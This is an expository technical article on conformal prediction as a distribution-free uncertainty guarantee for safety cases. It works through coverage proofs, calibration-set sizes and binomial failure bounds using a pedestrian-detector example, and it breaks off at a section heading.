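# Conformal prediction as a distribution-free uncertainty guarantee for safety certification

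## Safety certification and the idea of a prediction set

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns the output of a trained model into a set of possible answers. The user chooses how often the set may miss the true answer, say one time in twenty, and a calibration step sizes the sets so that on average they miss no more often than that. The method works with any model, from a linear regression to a deep neural network, and it needs no formula for the distribution of the data, which is why statisticians call its guarantee distribution-free. Nguyen, Barber and colleagues (2026), in *Preface to ‘Advancing uncertainty quantification in Artificial Intelligence systems using Conformal Prediction’*, list autonomous systems among the fields where it is most actively applied. Developers in that field face a requirement much older than machine learning: somebody has to show that a machine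 that can injure people is safe enough before it goes into service.

### Certification and the safety case

Certification is the formal decision, by an authority or an independent assessor, that a product meets the safety requirements for its intended use. In many industries, the developer supports this decision with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and environment. The main claim is about the whole system. It is supported by narrower claims about the system's parts, which are supported in turn by test results and analyses. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes an emerging consensus in industry and academia that systems with learned components also need arguments of this form.

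For conventional software, much of the lower part of the argument rests on written requirements. An engineer writes down what a function must do, a programmer implements it, and reviewers and testers check the program against the text. Learned perception does not fit this procedure well. A camera detector, for example, reports pedestrians to a vehicle's planner, the software that chooses path and speed. For each object it finds in an image, the detector returns a position and a score for each of three labels, pedestrian, cyclist and signpost. Nobody can write down what a pedestrian looks like in pixel values, which is why developers train a network on labelled examples, as *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) points out. For the same reason, a reviewer has no detailed specification to check the network against.

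Engineers can still write requirements for the result. Salay and colleagues cite an analysis that starts from the rule that a vehicle must stop at a crossing if a pedestrian is crossing, and derives the requirement that its detector must determine the position of pedestrians to within 50 cm. But no one can confirm that a network meets this requirement by reading its millions of numerical weights, and it would be rash to expect any network to meet it on every image.

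The remaining claim is about frequencies. Dong and colleagues argue that learned components need explicitly probabilistic claims, and they measure the probability of misclassifying a random input drawn from the conditions in which people will actually use the system. A safety case must then connect that probability to its top-level claim, and Salay and colleagues find that existing safety cases give little support for this connection. One published template includes sample claims that a vehicle averages at most 89 crashes per million miles and that a detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them, but it does not show how the detection rate affects the crash rate.

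### Why a score of 0.95 guarantees nothing

Suppose the detector finds an object at the kerb and returns 0.95 for pedestrian, 0.04 for cyclist and 0.01 for signpost. These numbers look like probabilities because they usually come from a softmax, a final step that converts the network's raw outputs into positive numbers that sum to one. Training adjusts the network's weights until the number for the correct label is high on the training images. Nothing in that procedure ensures that 95% of new objects scored 0.95 for pedestrian are pedestrians. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) write in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* that softmax outputs "may have been arbitrarily overfit or otherwise untrustworthy".

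One can check such numbers against outcomes. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (Bellotti and Zhao, 2025) gives the example of a weather forecaster who puts the chance of rain between 70% and 80% on 50 days in a year. The forecasts were about right if it rained on 38 of those days, but not if it rained on only 20. The same check on the detector would collect all objects with a pedestrian score near 0.95 and count how many were pedestrians. The share might be 95% or 80%, and one cannot tell which from the score alone.

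A prediction set replaces the single answer and its score with a set of answers. For the object at the kerb, the set might be {pedestrian, cyclist}, and the planner would then choose a speed that is safe for both. The guarantee applies to the procedure that produces the sets. Over many objects, at least a chosen share of the sets contain the true label.

### The terms, with the detector as example

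The user begins by fixing the error level, written α, which is the share of misses that the user tolerates. Coverage is the probability that the prediction set contains the true answer, so an error level of 0.05 means a target coverage of 1 − α, or 95%. In symbols, with X for the input, Y for the true answer and C(X) for the prediction set, the target is

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α.

The next step is to define a nonconformity score, a number that is larger when a possible answer fits the model's output less well. For labels, a simple choice is one minus the label's softmax output. The object at the kerb then scores 0.05 for pedestrian, 0.96 for cyclist and 0.99 for signpost.

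The calibration set consists of labelled examples that the developer has kept out of training. For the detector, it might hold 499 objects from road images, each with a label that a person has checked. The developer computes the nonconformity score of each object's true label and sorts the 499 scores from smallest to largest. The threshold is the score at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where n is the number of calibration examples. Here the rank is 500 × 0.95 = 475, so the threshold is the 475th smallest score. The prediction set for any new object contains every label whose score does not exceed the threshold.

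The prediction set for the object at the kerb depends on the calibration scores. Suppose the 475th score is 0.97. Then the softmax output for the true label was 0.03 or less in 25 of the 499 calibration cases, so the network was sometimes badly wrong. The prediction set includes every label with a softmax output of at least 0.03, which gives {pedestrian, cyclist} even though the output for pedestrian is 0.95. With a better network, the 475th score might be 0.20, and the same output of 0.95 would give {pedestrian} alone.

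For positions, the nonconformity score can likewise be the distance between a possible position and the one that the detector reports. If the 475th smallest distance among 499 calibration pedestrians is 80 cm, the prediction set is a disc of 80 cm radius around each reported position. Calibration gives the tolerance for a chosen failure rate, whereas the written requirement set a tolerance of 50 cm without specifying a failure rate. Papadopoulos, Proedrou and colleagues (2002) noted in *Inductive Confidence Machines for Regression* that one can also start with a region and calculate the highest confidence level at which it covers the true value. If 449 of the 499 distances are at most 50 cm, the confidence level for the 50 cm tolerance is 449/500, just under 90%.

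Both versions apply only to objects that the detector has found. A pedestrian it misses gets no score and no prediction set, and such a miss is worse for a planner than an error about a detected object. An extension of conformal prediction called risk control can instead bound the share of missed objects.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that reordering the data leaves their joint distribution unchanged. If the 499 calibration objects and the new object in front of the camera are exchangeable, the new object is no more likely than any of the others to have the largest score, the second largest, or any other rank. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but exchangeable data need not be independent. For example, images drawn one by one from a shuffled, fixed archive are exchangeable, although each draw changes what is left for the next. Calibrating in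 July sunshine and then driving in November dusk breaks the condition, and the developer can't detect this from the July images alone.

Given exchangeability, the coverage holds for any model and any nonconformity score, but the sets can be too large to be useful. Angelopoulos and Bates explain that if the scores are random noise, the sets become random samples of the labels, large enough to reach the target coverage but useless for any decision. A very small error level also makes the sets large, since a set with 100% coverage has to contain every possible answer. In the experiments of Papadopoulos and colleagues on Boston house prices, which ranged from 5,000 to 50,000 dollars, the best version gave intervals with a median width of 9,700 dollars at 90% confidence, 11,700 at 95% and 15,000 at 99%, the last of which is a third of the whole price range.

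The coverage in the formula is also marginal, meaning it is averaged over all inputs and all calibration sets the developer might have drawn. If one object in six appears at night, coverage of 98% by day and 80% at night gives an overall figure of 95%.

### Origins

The idea grew out of conversations at Royal Holloway, University of London, which Vladimir Vovk dates to the summer of 1996 in *Randomness, exchangeability, and conformal prediction* (2025). In *Learning by Transduction*, Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik (1998) attached a confidence value to each prediction of a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with a boundary fixed by a few of the training examples. On a test with 100 handwritten 2s and 7s, their new algorithm made five errors and the ordinary machine only one, so they kept the ordinary machine's predictions and added their confidence values. Their method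 had to redo all its computations for each new example. Papadopoulos and colleagues avoided this in 2002 by training the model once on one part of the data and calibrating on the rest, a method now known as split conformal prediction. Glenn Shafer coined the name "conformal predictor" in December 2003 while writing *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* (2005) with Vovk and Gammerman. Angelopoulos and Bates credit Jing Lei, Larry Wasserman and colleagues with bringing the method to a wide audience in the United States. The Washington Post used it to estimate outstanding votes on election night in 2020. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the drug company AstraZeneca used it to reduce the number of compounds that need laboratory tests.

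### The rules and the kinds of evidence

Certification of vehicles and aircraft takes place against published rules, and four sets of them recur in the literature on learned perception:

- ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), covers hazards from faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, such as a failed sensor or a software error.
- ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise without any fault, because the specification or the performance of a function is insufficient. A working detector that overlooks a pedestrian in the rain belongs here.
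- ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers the risk from errors and insufficient outputs of AI elements in road vehicles.
- The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has issued a concept paper, EASA's *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, on systems that assist human users or cooperate with them, and in November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation.

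An assessor who finds a conformal guarantee in a safety case has several kinds of evidence to weigh. Theorems, such as the one that split conformal prediction reaches its target coverage, hold for every model and data distribution that satisfy their assumptions. A proof cannot establish whether the traffic on a given road satisfies them. There are also impossibility theorems, which show that no method can provide certain stronger guarantees.

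Tests on recorded images and sensor data compare the target coverage with the observed coverage and show how large the prediction sets are with real detectors. The results depend heavily on how researchers divide the recordings. If they shuffle all the images before splitting them into calibration and test data, they create the exchangeability that the guarantee requires. A recording also does not change in response to the planner. In closed-loop trials, which researchers run in simulation or on physical vehicles and robots, the planner acts on the prediction sets, and its actions change what the camera records next. Safety-case documents contain few measurements of their own, but they tie the guarantee to a particular claim about the vehicle or aircraft, so an assessor can judge whether 95% coverage is enough to support that claim.

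## The proof that split conformal prediction reaches its target coverage

The coverage theorem for split conformal prediction has a short proof that an assessor can check by hand. It needs no facts about the network, the images or the roads, because it only involves counting how often one number out of n + 1 ranks among the largest. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) proves the theorem in four ways. The version below is closest to plain counting.

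### The algorithm

In general form, the procedure that sized the pedestrian detector's prediction sets has four steps:

1. Train the model on one part of the data and choose a nonconformity score s(x, y) for an input x and a possible answer y.
2. Compute the score of the true answer for each of the n calibration examples. Call these scores S₁, …, Sₙ.
3. Compute the rank k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up, and take the k-th smallest calibration score as the threshold q.
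4. For each new input x, put every answer y with s(x, y) ≤ q into the prediction set.

Calibration takes little work compared with training. Angelopoulos and Bates implement steps 2 to 4 for an image classifier in a few lines of Python, using about 500 calibration images.

### An example with nine scores

Suppose a developer has only nine calibration pedestrians. The score is again the distance between true and reported position, and the nine scores are 12, 15, 21, 24, 30, 38, 47, 62 and 110 cm. With α = 0.2 the rank is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is the eighth smallest score, 62 cm. The prediction set for a tenth pedestrian is a disc of radius 62 cm around the reported position.

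Suppose the distance for the tenth pedestrian is 55 cm, so the disc contains the true position. If the ten pedestrians are exchangeable, each of the ten distances was equally likely to come last. If the 110 cm or the 62 cm distance had come last, the threshold, which is the eighth smallest of the other nine distances, would have been 55 cm, and the disc would have missed. In the remaining eight cases, the threshold is 62 cm and the last distance is smaller. The disc therefore contains the true position in eight cases out of ten, which is the target of 80%. Any other ten distances give the same count, provided that no two are equal.

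### The general proof

Let Sₙ₊₁ be the score of the true answer for the new input. This score is unknown at prediction time, but the prediction set contains the true answer exactly when Sₙ₊₁ ≤ q. The scores of the wrong answers affect only the size of the set.

The same fixed function s produces all n + 1 scores, so reordering the examples just reorders the scores. Therefore, if the calibration examples and the new example are exchangeable, the scores are exchangeable too.

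We define the rank of the new score as one plus the number of calibration scores strictly below it. Since q is the k-th smallest calibration score, Sₙ₊₁ ≤ q exactly when at most k − 1 calibration scores are strictly below Sₙ₊₁. The set therefore contains the true answer exactly when the new score has rank k or lower.

If no two scores are equal, exchangeability gives the new score each rank from 1 to n + 1 with the same probability, 1/(n + 1). Hence

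P(Y ∈ C(X)) = k/(n + 1).

Because of the rounding, k is at least (n + 1)(1 − α) and exceeds it by less than one. Dividing by n + 1 gives both bounds:

1 − α ≤ P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

For 499 calibration objects and α = 0.05, the upper bound is 95.2%, so the coverage can hardly exceed the target.

The n + 1 in the rank formula accounts for the new example. Suppose the developer adds a tenth calibration pedestrian and takes the 80% quantile of the ten distances, which is the eighth smallest. The new score has eleven possible ranks, so the coverage is 8/11, or 73%. The formula instead gives a rank of ⌈0.8 × 11⌉ = 9 and a coverage of 9/11, or 82%. With 500 examples and a 95% target, coverage with the uncorrected quantile is only 0.2 percentage points below the target.

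The lower bound holds even if some scores are equal, but the upper bound can fail. Under the definition above, tied scores share the lowest of their ranks, so at least k of the n + 1 scores, and possibly more, have rank k or lower. Suppose the score is 0 for the label with the highest softmax output and 1 for the other two labels, and the top label is correct for 90% of objects. With a large calibration set and a target of 80%, the threshold is 0. Each prediction set then contains only the top label, and the coverage is 90%. With a target of 95%, the threshold is 1, and every set contains all three labels. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the coverage exceeds the usual upper bound by at most the probability that the new score ties with a calibration score. Breaking ties at random restores the upper bound, but Angelopoulos and Bates say practitioners usually ignore this step.

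### Where the quality of the model matters

Since the proof uses only the order of the scores, a bad model has the same coverage as a good one. Suppose a second detector is off by four times as much on each of the nine pedestrians. Its threshold is then 248 cm instead of 62 cm, and its discs also contain the true position 80% of the time. But a disc of almost 2.5 m radius around a pedestrian on the pavement may well reach into the traffic lane, and a planner that keeps the car out of the disc would brake for people who are standing still. Systematic faults also make the discs larger. If a misaligned camera shifts every reported position by two metres, the calibration distances are all around 200 cm, and the discs grow enough to make up for the shift. They do so only if the camera already had the fault during calibration.

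Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that the upper bound means the intervals are no wider than they need to be to compensate for the model's errors. An assessor who finds the coverage close to its target has therefore learned that the calibration worked, but still has to look at the size of the sets to judge the detector.

The theorem also allows the developer to choose the training data freely. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the calibration examples and the new example only need to be exchangeable given the training data. A developer may train on simulated images or recordings from another country, as long as the calibration examples come from the conditions in which the system will be used.

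The score can be chosen freely only if the choice doesn't depend on the calibration data. One exercise in the textbook concerns a developer who has two trained models and keeps the one with the smaller error on the calibration data. The calibration examples have then influenced the choice of score and the new example has not, so the n + 1 scores are no longer exchangeable. If the developer calibrates two equally good detectors with independent errors on nine pedestrians, with α = 0.2, and keeps the one with the smaller disc, its average coverage is 73%, not 80%. With 999 calibration examples and α = 0.1, the same choice lowers coverage by only about half a percentage point, though the loss grows with the number of models compared. Developers can avoid this loss by choosing the model on separate data, and an assessor has good reason to ask whether anyone looked at the calibration set before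 the model was final.

### How many calibration examples the method needs

The k-th smallest of n scores exists only if k is at most n. By convention, the threshold is infinite if k is larger, and the prediction set then contains every possible answer. The condition (n + 1)(1 − α) ≤ n rearranges to

n ≥ 1/α − 1.

An error level of 0.1 thus needs at least 9 calibration examples, 0.05 needs 19, 0.01 needs 99 and 0.001 needs 999. With 998 examples and α = 0.001, the rank is ⌈998.001⌉ = 999, one more than the number of scores. Every object then gets all three labels, and the region for a pedestrian's position is the whole plane. The theorem still holds because these sets have 100% coverage.

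No threshold chosen from 998 calibration scores can guarantee an error level of 0.001, because without ties a new score exceeds the largest of them with probability 1/999, which is more than 0.001. With 999 examples, the minimum for this level, the threshold is the largest calibration score, so a single mislabelled image can determine the size of every prediction set. An error level of one in a million requires 999,999 labelled examples.

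### Coverage with one calibration set

The theorem gives only marginal coverage, an average over possible calibration sets. Colombo (2026) notes in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* that, in practice, a predictor is calibrated once and then has to work on new samples. An assessor would therefore want to know the calibration-conditional coverage, which is the coverage over new inputs given the one calibration set in use. This coverage varies from one calibration set to another, and one can calculate exactly how if the data are independent draws from one distribution and the scores are continuous.

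Let F(t) be the probability that the true answer for a new input has a score of at most t. The coverage at threshold q is then F(q). For continuous scores, the values F(S₁), …, F(Sₙ) are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, whatever the model and the data. F preserves the order of the scores, so F(q) is the k-th smallest of these n values. It therefore follows the Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution, whose density is proportional to x^(k−1) (1 − x)^(n−k). Its mean is k/(n + 1), which agrees with the rank proof. If (n + 1)(1 − α) is a whole number, its variance is α(1 − α)/(n + 2).

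For α = 0.1 and n = 99, the rank is 90 and the coverage follows Beta(90, 10). The standard deviation is √(0.09/101), or 3.0 percentage points, and nine out of ten calibration sets give coverage between 84.7% and 94.4%. For n = 999, the distribution is Beta(900, 100), the standard deviation is 0.95 points, and the same range narrows to 88.4% to 91.5%. With either size, nearly half of calibration sets give coverage below the 90% target.

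The spread also appears with real data. Colombo ran split conformal prediction with α = 0.05 on ten random splits of several datasets. On CIFAR-10, a large collection of small photographs, the observed coverage averaged 94.7% with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. On a much smaller dataset of aerofoil noise measurements, it averaged 95.1% with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. Part of this variation comes from the finite test sets.

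Misses on new inputs are not independent, because all the inputs share one threshold. In the example with nine pedestrians, the discs miss both of two new pedestrians with probability 5.5%. If the misses were independent, each with probability 20%, that figure would be 4%. With 999 examples and α = 0.1, the probability of two misses is 1.01%, almost the same as the 1% expected under independence.

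*Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (Hulsman, 2022) proves that if ties can occur, the coverage is at least as likely to reach any given level as the Beta distribution implies, so the Beta distribution is a worst case.

The result requires independence, not just exchangeability. Suppose a developer randomly draws nine images from an archive of ten for calibration and uses the tenth as the new input. With α = 0.2, the marginal coverage is 80%. But once the nine images are known, so is the tenth, and the coverage given this calibration set is either 0 or 100%. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that the quantiles of the calibration scores must approach the true quantiles as the set grows, which exchangeability alone does not ensure.

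### A guarantee that holds for most calibration sets

Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, proved a guarantee of the kind that learning theorists call "probably approximately correct". It has two parameters, the error level and a small probability δ that the calibration set is unrepresentative. For independent draws from any distribution, with a probability of at least 1 − δ over the calibration set,

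coverage ≥ 1 − α − √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

The coverage is "approximately" correct because the bound allows a square-root margin, and "probably" correct because an unlucky calibration set can still violate the bound.

The proof again counts scores. For any error rate E larger than α, let the hard examples be the share E of all examples with the highest scores. Coverage falls below 1 − E only if the threshold is below the score of every hard example, which happens only if the calibration set contains n − k or fewer of them. The number of hard examples in n independent draws has a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability E. For n = 99, α = 0.1 and E = 0.15, the expected number is about 15, and coverage falls below 85% only if there are nine or fewer, which has a probability of 6%.

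Vovk also states the theorem in this exact binomial form. The square-root formula follows from it through Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far the average of independent results is likely to be from its expected value. Vovk calls this formula "simple but somewhat crude", and its crudeness matters most at small error levels. A developer who wants the coverage itself to reach 1 − α with probability 1 − δ can run the algorithm at an error level of α minus the margin. This works only if the margin is smaller than α, which requires more than ln(1/δ)/(2α²) calibration examples, or about 1.5 million for α = 0.001 and δ = 0.05.

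The exact form needs far fewer calibration examples. Suppose the developer uses the largest calibration score as the threshold. Coverage then falls below 1 − α only if none of the n calibration examples is among the hardest fraction α of cases, which has probability (1 − α)ⁿ. For α = 0.001, that probability drops below 5% at n = 2,995. A finite threshold requires only 999 examples, so 95% confidence in the coverage for the one calibration set in use requires about three times as many. For α = 0.05, the number rises from 19 to 59.

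Duchi (2025), in *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction*, gives an elementary proof of the simple formula and then a bound that is better suited to small error levels. Its margin is at most

8 ln(1/δ)/(3n) + √(2α(1 − α) ln(1/δ)/n).

The gain comes from the factor α(1 − α), the variance of a yes-or-no result that is negative with probability α. This factor shrinks with the error level, but Hoeffding's inequality replaces it with its largest possible value, 1/4. If the scores have a density, the same margin also limits how far the coverage can exceed its target, and both limits hold together with probability 1 − 2δ. Duchi adds that, by the central limit theorem, even estimating a predictor's coverage from n examples has an error of order at least √(α(1 − α)/n).

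Duchi uses the plain quantile of the calibration scores, without the correction for the new example. Both rules pick the same score in the three cases below, so the bounds are directly comparable. Each entry is the coverage that a calibration set reaches with at least 95% probability. The Duchi column uses a slightly sharper margin, from which the expression above follows.

| Calibration examples | Target coverage | Simple formula (Vovk) | Bound for small α (Duchi) | Exact value for continuous scores |
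|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 90% | 77.7% | 77.6% | 84.7% |
| 999 | 90% | 86.1% | 87.2% | 88.4% |
| 9,999 | 99% | 97.8% | 98.7% | 98.8% |

In the last row, the simple formula allows a miss rate of 2.2%, more than double the error level, even though the calibration set has almost 10,000 examples. An assessor can compute the exact value from n, k and δ with any statistics program, so there is little reason to use the looser formulas in a safety case. They are more useful in theoretical work; Duchi, for example, extends the argument to weighted forms of coverage.

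To have a 95% probability of at least 90% coverage with 999 calibration examples, the developer has to lower the nominal error level from 0.1 to about 0.061 using the simple formula, or to about 0.085 using the exact calculation. Either change enlarges the prediction sets. The 95% probability is over random draws of the calibration set, and the 90% coverage is an average over new inputs, so neither is the probability that a vehicle completes a trip without a miss.

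Engineers have long used guarantees of this form, which Hulsman traces to the tolerance regions that statisticians have studied since the 1940s. A tolerance region contains a stated share of a population with a stated confidence. Hulsman also shows how such a guarantee gives a lower bound on marginal coverage. If coverage is at least 90% for at least 95% of calibration sets, average coverage over all sets is at least 0.90 × 0.95, or 85.5%, even if coverage is zero for the rest.

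Vovk notes that the guarantee is very similar to the one from an ordinary test on held-out data. If a test of the 50 cm requirement finds 50 misses among 499 pedestrians, the usual binomial bound gives 95% confidence that at least 87% of future pedestrians from the same distribution will be within tolerance. Conformal prediction fixes the number of misses instead of the tolerance, but both calculations use the same binomial distribution and need independent draws from the conditions of use. A given number of examples therefore provides about the same statistical assurance with either method. Conformal prediction adds a prediction set for each new input, which a planner can use while driving.

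### Full conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction is a special case of an older method, full conformal prediction, and takes much less computation. Full conformal prediction uses all the data for both training and calibration. To decide whether an answer y belongs in the prediction set for a new input, it adds the input to the data with y as its provisional label, trains the model on all n + 1 examples, and computes every example's score under this model. It keeps y if the new example's score is no larger than the k-th smallest of the other n scores. When y is the true answer and the training does not depend on the order of the data, the new example is treated like all the others in training, so the rank argument applies as before. Using all the data can make the prediction sets smaller, but the model has to be trained again for every possible answer to every new input. For the detector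 with three labels, that would mean three training runs per object. Full conformal prediction also lacks a general calibration-conditional guarantee. For continuously distributed inputs, Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a score for which the coverage, conditional on the data, is zero with probability close to α. The score is artificial, and they expect common scores to behave better in many cases, but no theorem guarantees this for every score, whereas Vovk's theorem holds for every score in the split version.

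## Why coverage is not a bound on the probability of failure

Vovk's theorem gives an assessor a coverage figure that holds for most calibration sets. But the decision to certify a system usually depends on an upper bound on how often something unsafe happens. Coverage alone doesn't supply that bound, because a prediction set can contain the true answer by containing every answer. Suppose a developer has to predict whether each run of a vehicle will end safely or in a collision. Returning the set {safe, collision} for every run gives 100% coverage, even if every run ends in a collision.

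### A counterexample with two calibration runs

*On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals* (Coppola and Mazo, 2025) illustrates this point with a calibration set of two independent runs, each scored 1 if unsafe and 0 if safe. The unknown probability of an unsafe run is b. At an error level of two thirds, the rank formula sets the threshold to the smaller of the two scores. If at least one run was safe, the threshold is 0 and the prediction set for the next run is {safe}. If both runs were unsafe, the threshold is 1 and the set contains both outcomes.

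| Calibration runs | Probability | Prediction set | Coverage for new runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both safe | (1 − b)² | {safe} | 1 − b |
| One safe, one unsafe | 2b(1 − b) | {safe} | 1 − b |
| Both unsafe | b² | {safe, unsafe} | 1 |

In this case, Vovk's theorem guarantees that, for any limit E, coverage is at least 1 − E with a probability of at least E². If E = 0.8, at least 64% of calibration pairs must give a coverage of 20% or more. Suppose the true b is 0.9, which is above the limit. Every pair that includes a safe run gives the set {safe}, which covers only 10% of new runs. The other 81% of pairs consist of two unsafe runs and give the set of all outcomes, which has 100% coverage. The theorem therefore holds only because of sets that give the user no information. The same happens whenever b exceeds E, since b² is then larger than E². Coppola and Mazo also simulated 99 limits with 50,000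 calibration pairs each. When b was just above the limit, only the set of all outcomes reached the required coverage.

Suppose the probability of an unsafe run is 0.9, and the developer observes one safe and one unsafe run and so obtains the set {safe}. The developer would be wrong to conclude with 64% confidence that the probability of an unsafe run is at most 0.8. Coppola and Mazo infer that this kind of conformal prediction cannot provide a valid confidence interval for that probability.

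A 64% confidence interval may be wrong for up to 36% of data sets, so a single wrong case doesn't refute it. A developer might report an upper limit of 0.8 on b, the probability of failure, if the prediction set is {safe}, and no limit if the set contains both outcomes. This report is wrong only if b is above 0.8 and at least one of the two runs was safe. When b is above 0.8, the probability of at least one safe run is 1 − b², which is less than 36%. With b = 0.9, the report is wrong for 19% of pairs of runs. The rule therefore has its stated confidence, but showing this required translating each possible prediction set into a claim about b and working out how often that claim is false. The coverage theorem doesn't include this step, and a safety case that quotes only the coverage figure omits it.

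### The control papers that Coppola and Mazo criticise

The criticism concerns three papers on the safety of control systems. *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (Lin and Bansal, 2023) uses a neural network to mark the starting states from which a controller should be able to avoid a collision. Lin and Bansal draw random starting states from the marked region, simulate a run from each, and count the collisions. In an example with three cars, 731 of 3,684,118 runs failed. They use conformal prediction to argue that the safe share of the region follows a Beta distribution whose parameters come from the observed count.

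Lin and Bansal's result for the three cars, at most 0.021% unsafe starting states with 90% confidence, stands despite a valid objection to its derivation. Coppola and Mazo object that the theorem requires the user to fix α and E before seeing the calibration data. The Beta distribution describes how coverage varies between calibration sets when the rank is fixed in advance, but here the safe share is fixed and the count varies. However, the inequality Lin and Bansal use to compute their bound is the standard one for a proportion. They also derive it from scenario optimisation, a method in control theory for obtaining guarantees from random samples.

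*Reachability Analysis for Black-Box Dynamical Systems* (Chilakamarri, Feng and Bansal, 2024) uses the same conformal guarantee for systems whose equations of motion are hidden inside a simulator, including a four-legged robot. The objection to the derivation applies here too.

Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), by contrast, prove the standard bound directly from the binomial distribution in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, and only remark afterwards that conformal prediction reduces to it when applied to yes-or-no data. Coppola and Mazo write that they have disproved this remark, but their own example supports it. For one unsafe run out of two, the standard bound at 64% confidence is exactly 0.8, the limit that the developer above reports.

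There appears to be no published reply to the note and no corrected version of the three papers. The machine-learning conference ICML listed the note in 2026 as a poster by Coppola and Espinosa, with the same abstract.

### Clopper–Pearson and the zero-failure bound

For statistical safety claims, Coppola and Mazo recommend confidence intervals for a proportion. The best-known exact version is the one that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. The assessor decides what counts as a failure, has the developer carry out n independent runs in the conditions of use, and counts the failures, k. The upper bound is the largest failure probability q for which

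P(at most k failures in n runs) ≥ δ.

The bound is the highest failure probability at which a result this good would not be too surprising. Whatever the true failure probability is, the bound falls below it with probability at most δ. Vincent and colleagues note that no method can improve on this bound without adding its own random numbers.

If no run fails, the formula becomes very simple. The probability of n successes in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ, so the bound is the q that solves (1 − q)ⁿ = δ. Let α now stand for the highest failure probability that the assessor accepts. The bound is at most α if (1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − α) ≤ ln δ, and dividing by ln(1 − α), which is negative, reverses the inequality:

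n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

For α = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 2.996/0.01005 = 298.1, so the developer needs 299 runs without a failure. At 95% confidence, the number is close to 3/α. For α = 0.001 it is 2,995, the same number that a conformal predictor needs when it uses its largest calibration score as the threshold.

To show a failure probability of at most 1% with 95% confidence, the developer needs 299 runs if none fail, 473 if one fails and 628 if two fail. The developer also has to fix the number of runs beforehand. If a developer plans 299 runs, sees one failure and then extends the test to 473, a system with a failure probability of exactly 1% has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing is 7.6% instead of 5%. A system with a failure probability of 0.1% is well within the 1% limit, but it has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 runs and so not passing the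 planned test.

Vincent and colleagues add a correction for developers who test several controllers and keep the one with the lowest bound. With ten controllers and 95% confidence for each, the guaranteed confidence for the winner is 0.95¹⁰, or 60%. To restore 95%, each controller needs 525 runs without a failure instead of 299. If the runs take place in a simulator, the bound applies only to the simulator. Because no simulator matches reality exactly, Vincent and colleagues show that the developer has to add to the bound the largest possible difference between the simulated and real failure probabilities. With 299 runs without a failure and a difference of up to half a percentage point, the bound rises from 1% to 1.5%.

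### Coverage claims from small calibration sets

Confidence intervals account for sample size, so a small sample gives a visibly weak bound. But the usual coverage statement looks the same for 10 calibration examples as for 10,000. Two papers from December 2025 deal with this problem.

*A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2025) argues that marginal coverage relies on frequent recalibration with fresh data, and that this is infeasible in a clinic. Someone who reads that the theory holds for calibration sets of any size may conclude that a small one is good enough.

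In one experiment, a classifier was trained on 10,000 microscope images of colon tissue, sorted into nine tissue types, and then calibrated many times for a target coverage of 90%. With 10 calibration images, average coverage was above 90%, as guaranteed, but 19% of the calibration sets gave coverage below 85%. With 200 images, almost none did. These results agree with the Beta distribution of coverage, which gives a probability of falling below 85% of 0.85¹⁰, or 19.7%, for 10 images and about 1.5% for 200.

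The experiment thus confirms known theory, and the criticism concerns how people interpret that theory. Kladny and colleagues also consider the guarantee for a single calibration set, and say it is informative only when that set is very large. This is too pessimistic. If the threshold is the largest calibration score, 29 calibration images are enough for at least 90% coverage with 95% confidence, since 0.9²⁹ is below 5%, although this threshold makes the prediction sets larger.

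Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025) propose accepting that trade-off deliberately in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*. They work on surrogate models, which are fast learned approximations of computationally demanding simulations, such as those of air pressure on an aircraft's surface. Data points can be hard to obtain, and engineers often want separate error margins for different regions of the aircraft, which leaves few points for each. With 100 calibration points and a target coverage of 90%, about 10% of conformal predictors have an actual coverage below 86%.

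Their guarantee has the same two-part form as Vovk's. The user states a minimum coverage and a confidence, and the software finds the lowest rank that provides both. With 100 calibration points, a minimum coverage of 90% and a confidence of 95%, the threshold moves from the 91st smallest score to the 96th, and average coverage rises to 95%. In their running example, where the model's errors follow a normal distribution, the intervals become about a fifth wider. For large calibration sets, the two thresholds are almost the same.

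Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues describe the guarantee as relevant for any dataset size, but no choice of rank avoids the limit set by the zero-failure formula. With fewer than 29 points, the user cannot guarantee at least 90% coverage at 95% confidence and has to accept a weaker guarantee. Twenty points support a minimum of 86%. This is an advantage for an assessor, because a shortage of data is visible in the stated guarantee. However, the guarantee is still about coverage, and there are two more gaps between coverage and harm.

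### Misses that matter and misses that don't

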